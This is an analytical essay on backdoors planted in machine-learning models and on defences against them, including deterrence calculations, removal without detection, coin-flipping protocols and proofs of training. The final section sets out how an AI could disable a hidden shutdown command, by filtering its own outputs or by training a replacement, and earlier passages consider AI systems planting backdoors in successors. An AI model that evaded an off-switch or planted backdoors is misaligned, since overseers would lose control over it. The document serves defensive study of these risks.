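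The argument requires that even a bad obfuscator leave the program's behaviour unchanged. In 2016 Marc Fischlin and three colleagues considered obfuscators that might change it. They combined four obfuscators into one that is secure if any three of them are, and proved that no method that treats the obfuscators as black boxes can do the same with three obfuscators when only two are secure. In the same year Prabhanjan Ananth and four colleagues showed that one secure obfuscator is enough, given LWE or an assumption related to discrete logarithms. In 2017 Ananth, Jain and Sahai replaced those assumptions with the existence of one-way functions. Both of Ananth's results require the secure obfuscator and the extra assumption to withstand attacks that take subexponential time.

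In theory, a planter could therefore hedge the obfuscation theorem fairly well by layering candidate obfuscators, but each layer enlarges the program. If each obfuscator squared its size, a network with a million weights would grow to the equivalent of 10¹² weights after one layer and 10²⁴ after two. Honest suppliers would have to use the same layers. If obfuscation is impossible, as it would be in Minicrypt, combining candidate obfuscators would not help.

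### An inspector that comes back later

The planter chooses a scheme once, but the inspector can keep a copy of the model and examine it again whenever mathematics improves. According to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, the NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries already do the same with encrypted information, collecting it now to decrypt once they can.

Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the inspector has a 2 per cent chance each year of acquiring an attack on the planter's scheme, its chance of having one is 18 per cent after ten years and 45 per cent after thirty. The actual risk is zero if the hardness assumption is true. Otherwise it would vary from year to year and could jump when a new AI model appears.

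How much a late discovery matters depends on the planter's purpose. A supplier that wants to manipulate one year's loan decisions may not care if the bank finds the backdoor in its old classifier ten years later, unless the bank can still sue. A system that plants a backdoor in a successor meant to last for centuries needs it to stay hidden from every inspector that appears in that time, including the successor itself.

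A developer that regularly retrains a model can switch to a better cryptographic scheme for its backdoor with each new version. This helps keep the backdoor working, but anyone who kept an old version can still inspect it for evidence of earlier planting. People who use a backdoor as an off-switch care mainly about keeping it working, but they can replace a weakened scheme only while they control the weights, and they would need the switch most after losing that control.

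### Breaks that nobody announces

An inspector who finds an attack may tell nobody. Coppersmith explains that IBM's team did not publish differential cryptanalysis because it worked against many ciphers, and the team feared that publishing it could harm national security. After discussions with the NSA, IBM also withheld its design rules, because they would have revealed the technique and removed an advantage the United States had over other countries. A cipher designer in those years could have concluded from all the published evidence that a cipher was sound when IBM and the NSA already knew how to attack it.

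Planters in 2026 are in a similar position. In their December statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had found had always existed, but did not say exactly when they found them. Someone who planted a backdoor in August with one of the affected algorithms cannot tell whether a company could already break it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it. It is even harder for a planter to learn about an attack that a company has not finished than about one it is hiding.

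Some people outside the AI companies know more than the public. WPXI reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing but said he could not yet share all the details. A planter's estimate of the risk may therefore depend on whether the planter knows people with this kind of information.

Reports also conflict on whether the companies have paused their search for attacks, as the government asked. According to VandeHei, officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) concludes from the joint statement that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be continuing their tests, but the sentence it quotes says only that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Faisal's *NSA Weighs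 Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, that Google's had almost stopped in November and that OpenAI had paused too. Both reports could be accurate if the companies have stopped looking for new attacks but still test what each new model can do.

The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research and let the agency see important findings first, according to Faisal. It has not decided whether to adopt them. Such rules would make it more likely that a government inspector knows of attacks that no planter outside the government has heard of.

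Keeping an attack secret helps an inspector catch planters, because they go on using the broken scheme. It is less useful for deterring them, since planters who do not suspect an attack have no reason to hold back. An inspector that prefers deterrence could demonstrate its ability without revealing its method, for example by winning thousands of rounds of the CLWE guessing game. Most planters would then avoid CLWE, which suits a bank that only wants a clean model, but some might switch to a scheme the inspector cannot break.

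### When planting pays

The probability of detection needed to deter planting a backdoor depends on the planter's potential gain and penalty. Suppose the planter gains G if the backdoor goes unnoticed and loses L if the inspector detects it, which happens with probability p. An honest supplier gains and loses nothing. Planting brings an average gain of (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only if p is below G/(G + L). If the penalty is nine times the gain, planting is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of detection is below 10 per cent.

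By this measure, a penalty of nine times the gain would not deter the planter in the example of 1,000 assumptions, even against an inspector who finds every attack that exists, because the chance of detection is only 5.3 per cent. The penalty would have to be more than 18 times the gain to deter the planter, or more than 37 times if the inspector is only as able as the planter and searches independently.

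The p in the formula is the planter's own estimate, so a suspected attack can deter planting as well as a real one. A planter who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the inspector has a secret break, and is certain the inspector would use it, should not plant at nine to one even if no break exists. The December statement may have deterred some planters this way, although it named no algorithm. The possibility of later inspection also raises p. At the 2 per cent yearly risk, the cumulative chance of detection passes 10 per cent in the sixth year.

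The calculation makes three assumptions that can fail. It assumes the planter cares only about the average outcome, but a cautious planter would need better odds and a desperate one might accept worse. It also assumes that detection cancels the gain. A planter who has already used the backdoor may keep what it won, in which case planting is worthwhile whenever p is below G/L, or 11 per cent when L is nine times G. Finally, it assumes the planter could bear the full penalty. If the planter can lose only five times the gain, planting is worthwhile up to a detection chance of about 17 per cent, even if the contract sets a higher penalty.

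False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest suppliers may be punished too. If the penalty is nine times the gain from planting and the inspector wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest suppliers, the detection rate needed to deter planting rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. The statistical backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues is an extreme case. An inspector with an advantage of 0.01 might accuse 50.5 per cent of planters and 49.5 per cent of honest suppliers. Deterring planting would then require a penalty about 50 times the gain, and about half of honest suppliers would suffer it.

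Deterrence can fail even when detection is likely, if the inspector cannot prove to others what it has found. Suppose the inspector detects half of all backdoors and refuses those models, but can convince a court in only one in ten of those detections. If the penalty is nine times the planter's gain G, the planter gains G half the time and loses 9G one time in twenty, for an average profit of 0.05G. If the inspector always detected the backdoor but could never prove it, the planter would neither gain nor lose by trying.

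An inspector who recovers the key to a CLWE backdoor can prove the backdoor exists by giving the key to a court, which can quickly check it against the weights. The court also needs evidence that the inspector did not alter the weights to frame the supplier, so both parties should sign a record of the model at delivery. Producing the key also reveals that the inspector can break CLWE, and the inspector may prefer keeping that ability secret to winning one case.

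Two AI systems that share a successor may have no court to go to. The injured system would then have to impose the penalty itself, and it may have no means left to do so if it has already handed its resources to a successor that obeys the other system.

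## Whether the inspector needs to find the backdoor

An inspector that can make a model safe doesn't need a court or evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare making a model safe in this way to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They borrow the comparison from the cryptographer Or Zamir. An inspector with such a treatment for models would have much less need to break hardness assumptions. But some of the available methods depend on hardness assumptions, and a planter able to break those assumptions could get around the methods.

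### Removal without detection

The method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues builds on work from the 1980s about correcting faulty programs. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) gives the example of a calculator that occasionally makes mistakes. Someone who needs 595 + 1431 cannot tell whether the calculator gets that sum wrong. But they can pick a random number r and use the calculator to work out 595 + r and 1431 − r, then add the two results. If the calculator fails on a random 15 per cent of calculations, all three steps are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer almost always gives the correct sum.

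A malicious supplier chooses its errors, so the inspector has to choose its questions more carefully. Suppose a bank's model should compute a linear score, which multiplies each number in an application by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The supplier may have arranged a false score for one applicant. The bank can find that applicant's correct score in four steps:

1. It picks two random points on a straight line through the applicant's data, in such a way that each point, taken alone, looks like any other random input.
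2. It asks the model for the scores at those two points.
3. It works out what the applicant's score must be, since a linear score changes at a constant rate along a line.
4. It repeats this many times and takes the median.

The bank never uses the model's own answer for the applicant. If the supplier has falsified many answers, the model will fail an ordinary accuracy test. If it has falsified only a few, the random points will usually miss them.

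Extending the line magnifies small errors, because in many dimensions the two random points tend to lie close together and far from the applicant. With 100 numbers in each application, the proof guarantees a score within 1 point only if the model is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a point on most inputs. The supplier can still choose where the score falls within that margin. If the noise in the true scores is harmless, the bank can use correctly labelled examples to remove any systematic bias.

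The bank can rebuild the whole model for some yes-or-no rules. Any such rule is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of yeses among a chosen set of inputs is odd or even. The method applies when every parity's weight in the true rule is either zero or at least τ in size. An algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 finds the parities with large weights by querying the suspect model. If the model is accurate enough, the supplier cannot have shifted any weight by more than τ/3. Parities with nonzero weights in the true rule therefore still have weights of at least τ - τ/3 = 2τ/3 in size, while the others have at most τ/3, so the algorithm returns the same list whatever the supplier did. The bank then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from its own clean examples, so the rebuilt model contains nothing that the supplier chose.

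None of these guarantees depends on a hardness assumption, so they hold in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds. They hold even against a planter with unlimited computing power, and the inspector needs only black-box access. The only security assumption is that the correct answers follow a rule of the required kind, on inputs spread evenly over a known range.

A hardness conjecture matters only for whether the bank gains anything by using the supplier's model. Suppose the true rule depends on 10 of 1,024 yes-or-no inputs. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such rules from random examples alone as the number of inputs grows. The bank can learn the rule efficiently if it can query the supplier's model. A superintelligent bank that refuted the conjecture could train its own model without the supplier.

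In this example, the proof holds only if the supplier's model is wrong on at most one input in about 38 million. To confirm that with 95 per cent confidence, the bank would have to test the model on about 113 million clean examples and find no errors.

### Rules with too little structure

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also cover polynomials, which can include products and powers of the inputs. For a polynomial of degree d, the bank queries d + 1 points on each line, but the method magnifies errors by a factor that grows roughly as the number of inputs to the power d.

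Much of this growth is unavoidable. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball of radius 1 lies close to its surface. A score equal to 1 minus the squared distance from the centre is therefore below 0.01 on more than 99 per cent of the ball, but it is 1 at the centre. A model that always answers 0 would look accurate to within 0.01, and querying it could not reveal whether the correct answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

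If the correct answers follow no pattern, the answer to one input reveals nothing about the answer to another, and cleaning a model takes at least as much computation as learning the rule from scratch. Language models lie somewhere between this case and polynomials, and nobody knows whether the method can work for them. Vaikuntanathan's *Cryptography and AI* cites an encouraging 2025 finding that a language model's predictions after one opening, such as the start of a children's story, are approximately a weighted combination of its predictions after unrelated strings of words. An inspector might therefore work out how a clean model would respond to a suspicious prompt from its responses to prompts the planter could not foresee. The inspector would still need to get the right weights from a source the planter does not control.

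### Noise added to the input

A simpler defence is to run the model on many slightly altered copies of each input and average the answers. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this for models whose answers lie between −1 and 1. If the bank adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, the averaged answers for two inputs at distance t differ by at most about 3.84t/σ, however the supplier built the model. This guarantee needs no hardness assumption either, and for any chosen precision, a fixed number of runs is enough to estimate the average.

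To use the guarantee, the bank must know how far triggers can lie from ordinary inputs. A CLWE key with 100 coordinates moves an input by a distance of 20. To limit the resulting change in the answer to 0.2, the bank would need σ to be about 384, and noise that large would overwhelm inputs whose numbers are around 1. With σ = 1, the bound is about 77, which is useless because two answers can never differ by more than 2. A planter who knows σ can also design a backdoor to withstand the noise, for example by protecting a signature with an error-correcting code.

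More noise also makes the model less accurate. The theorem bounds this loss only loosely. If the correct answer can change by 1 over a distance of √d, where d is the number of inputs, the average error may rise by up to 2σ. At σ = 0.5, that is half the width of the scale. The loss may be much smaller in practice, and the bank can measure it on clean data.

Noise does not help if the supplier has falsified every answer in a neighbourhood. Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues proved a similar guarantee in 2019 for models that choose between categories. If the noise has σ = 0.5 and 90 per cent of the noisy copies of an input get the same answer, the smoothed model gives that answer everywhere within a distance of 0.64. But that answer may be wrong, because a supplier who wants one person's loan approved can make the model approve every application close to that person's, and the noisy copies will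 then all be approved too. Such a neighbourhood is too small a share of all possible inputs to show up in an accuracy test. The method for linear scores avoids this problem because its questions are spread over the whole range of inputs.

### Tossing a coin with the planter

A bank can block the CLWE, planted-clique and statistical backdoors by generating its own random numbers for training, if it can check that the supplier used them. Two AI systems training a joint successor need to generate the numbers together, because either one could plant a backdoor if it supplied them alone.

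Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, solved this problem for a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin for the car. The version below gives the planter and the inspector the couple's roles and uses very small numbers:

1. The planter picks two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 7 and 11, and sends their product, 77.
2. The inspector picks a secret number, such as 10. It squares the number, divides by 77 and sends the remainder, 23.
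3. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave remainder 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol gives +1 for 10 and 67, and −1 for 32 and 45. The planter guesses the symbol of the inspector's number.
4. The inspector reveals that the number was 10. The coin is heads if the planter guessed correctly and tails if not.

By sending 23, the inspector commits to a number without revealing it. The planter can work out all four candidates but can't tell which one the inspector chose, so even a planter with unlimited computing power guesses correctly exactly half the time. Cryptographers call such a commitment statistically hiding. The inspector could cheat by waiting for the guess and then claiming that its number was 32 instead of 10, but it would need to know both numbers. Anyone who knows both can factor 77, because their difference, 22, shares the factor 11 with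 it. Blum assumed that factoring the product of two 80-digit primes would be infeasible.

The planter might instead send a product for which all the candidates have the same symbol. Blum guards against this with 80 random challenges. Such a product passes each challenge only half the time, so its chance of passing all 80 is 2⁻⁸⁰, however powerful the planter is.

The two sides can also toss many coins at once. The inspector commits to a long random string, the planter replies with a string of its own, the inspector reveals its string, and they add the two strings bit by bit, modulo 2. If the commitment is statistically hiding, the planter cannot adapt its string to the inspector's, so the sum is random even if the planter has unlimited computing power.

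The inspector's honesty still depends on a hardness assumption. Any commitment that reveals nothing about the inspector's choice must be consistent with more than one choice, so an inspector with unlimited computing power could find another and switch to it. An inspector that can factor Blum's numbers can choose the result of every coin flip. A bank has little reason to do this to its own classifier, but one of two rival AI systems might do it to plant a backdoor. Other kinds of commitment prevent the switch but let an opponent with unlimited computing power read the committed value. At least one of the two systems must therefore rely on the other being unable to solve some hard problem.

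Blum expected the factors to stay secret for only a limited time, so he proposed barring both sides from going to court more than five years after their product was published. Researchers factored a 160-digit number of this kind in 2003. Commitments don't have to rely on factoring, since cryptographers can now build statistically hiding ones from any one-way function.

Either side can also refuse to finish. A planter who dislikes the result might claim that the connection failed and ask to start again. One restart raises its chance of getting heads from 50 to 75 per cent. Blum's remedy is a judge who makes both sides complete the protocol. Restarts help a planter less if it needs a very unlikely result. If only one random string in 2¹⁰⁰ would suit it, a thousand restarts raise its chance to about 2⁻⁹⁰.

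Using fair coins makes a network only as safe as an honestly trained one. Someone with a good enough lattice algorithm could still find usable patterns in the honestly trained networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study.

### Proofs that an unlimited planter cannot fake

The inspector must also know that the supplier trained the model with the agreed random numbers, data and program. It could repeat the training, but then it would not need the supplier. In an interactive proof, the supplier instead answers a series of random questions about the computation. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum described an efficient version in 2008. The time needed to check the proof grows with the size of the input and the number of steps that must run in sequence, but hardly at all with the total amount of computation.

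The proof turns the supplier's claim into a chain of claims about polynomials. To defend a false claim, the supplier has to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. The inspector chooses a point at random only after receiving the polynomial, so if there are 2⁶¹ points to choose from, a wrong polynomial passes with probability at most 3/2⁶¹. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that the inspector accepts a false claim is less than one in 700 trillion. Greater intelligence does not improve the supplier's chances, because it has to send each polynomial before it learns which point the inspector will check.

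This argument requires exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers during training. The inspector must therefore tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest supplier could use that tolerance to shrink a large error a little in each round until it disappears. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof system that prevents this for computations made of additions and multiplications. The paper sets the tolerances by working backwards from the last check, so that a large error in the result will very probably still be too large at every later check. The inspector always accepts a result that is close enough to the exact one, and with high probability rejects one that is too far off, "however powerful" the supplier is.

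Many practical systems use short certificates instead, which cryptographers call arguments. The supplier typically records the whole computation, publishes a short hash of the record, and then reveals the few parts that the inspector wants to check. Because there are far more possible records than hashes, many records have the same hash. A supplier who could find two records with the same hash could show whichever one passed the check, so the certificate is convincing only if the supplier cannot find such a pair. Das and colleagues also construct a version with only two messages, which relies on a cryptographic assumption and is guaranteed only against suppliers whose computing resources are below a set limit.

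A system that can break hardness assumptions may therefore be able to find other people's backdoors, but also to certify training that never took place. The table compares the methods. In a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier convinces the inspector without revealing private information such as its training data.

| Method | If the planter can break the assumptions | If the inspector can break them |
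|---|---|---|
| Removal without detection | The guarantee still holds | No effect on the guarantee |
| Coin toss in which the inspector commits | The planter still cannot bias the coins | The inspector can choose the coins |
| Interactive proof | The planter still cannot prove a false claim | No effect on the guarantee |
| Interactive zero-knowledge proof based on one-way functions | The planter still cannot prove a false claim | The inspector may learn the private information |
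| Short certificate | The planter may be able to certify a false claim | No effect, unless the certificate also has to protect private information |

People who ask a superintelligent system to train a model should therefore prefer an interactive proof to a short certificate. Later discoveries do less damage to a certificate than to a hidden backdoor, because an inspector can search an old model with new mathematics, but a planter has to forge a certificate before handing it over. An attack that nobody finds until 2030 does not cast doubt on a certificate reliably dated to 2026, though an attack that the planter already knew in secret would.

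### The cost of checking

Training is awkward to verify because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Training a 50-layer network for 100,000 steps takes at least 5 million sequential operations. In the system of Das and colleagues, the precision the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of sequential operations. By that bound, each number could need millions of bits, far more than networks normally use.

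The supplier could instead send the weights after every step and prove the steps one at a time, which would keep each proof shallow. The inspector would then have to receive 100,000 copies of the model. Sending a short hash in place of each copy would avoid this, but would bring back the dependence on hardness assumptions.

Producing a proof also takes the supplier considerably more work than honest training alone. Vafa said in April 2026 that researchers were actively working on making such proofs efficient but still had a long way to go because good models are so large. One example of this work, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), concerns zero-knowledge proofs of training for language models.

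### Suppliers who provide the expertise

Even a perfect proof that took no computation to produce would establish only that the supplier followed a particular program. That is enough for a client who wrote the program and only needs the hardware to run it. But a bank that relies on Snoogle to choose the design cannot judge whether the design contains a backdoor. Snoogle could specify a program that openly installs a signature check, describe the check as a security feature, and then truthfully prove that it ran the program. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it to future work.

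The training data present the same problem. Vafa compares verified training with secure joint computation, where cryptography can force people to follow a protocol but cannot control the inputs they choose or stop them from quitting. If the supplier provides the data, it can poison them and then train on them honestly. Two capable AI systems would be better placed than the bank, because both could study the program and the data before training. But an inspector may read every detail of a design without understanding its purpose, as outsiders did with the tables in DES.

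Removing a backdoor without detecting it avoids this weakness, because the bank doesn't need to know anything about how the supplier built the model. But it must know what kind of rule the correct answers follow, and few real tasks are known to follow a rule that the theorems cover.

### Undetectable but removable

Goldwasser and colleagues show that someone who plants a backdoor can prevent a client from removing it by training the model a little further. The planter can convert any network into one that behaves the same but that ordinary gradient-based training cannot change at all. The conversion adds one layer and increases the number of weights by at most a constant factor. The converted network has enough redundancy that a small change to any single weight leaves its answers the same. Gradient-based training works by measuring the effect of such changes, so it makes no adjustments.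 A client who tried further training would notice that the weights never moved, which is suspicious, but would not have removed the backdoor.

Aaronson points out that an AI with more control over its own operation could disable a shutdown command without finding it. It could put itself inside a simple program that overwrites any output that looks like obedience to such a command. It could also train a second AI that pursues the same goals but lacks the hidden command. Neither approach requires the AI to solve a lattice problem or forge a signature, so the shutdown command could fail even if every hardness assumption is true.

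Both approaches have drawbacks. The surrounding program can block a shutdown message, but if the command makes the network produce nonsense, blocking the nonsense does not restore the answer the AI would have given. An AI that trains a replacement needs computing power and has to make sure the replacement shares its goals, which is the problem its makers faced. The AI could train the replacement on its own answers to ordinary questions, much as the bank rebuilds a yes-or-no rule, but no theorem guarantees that this removes the command from a language model.

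Aaronson leaves open how to define an "unremovable" backdoor, but suggests it might be one that an AI can remove only by giving up more of its capabilities than it is willing to lose. By that standard, a backdoor used as an off-switch becomes less secure as it gets easier for the AI to train a replacement for itself. People who rely on the off-switch would also need to control the computers the AI could use for that training.
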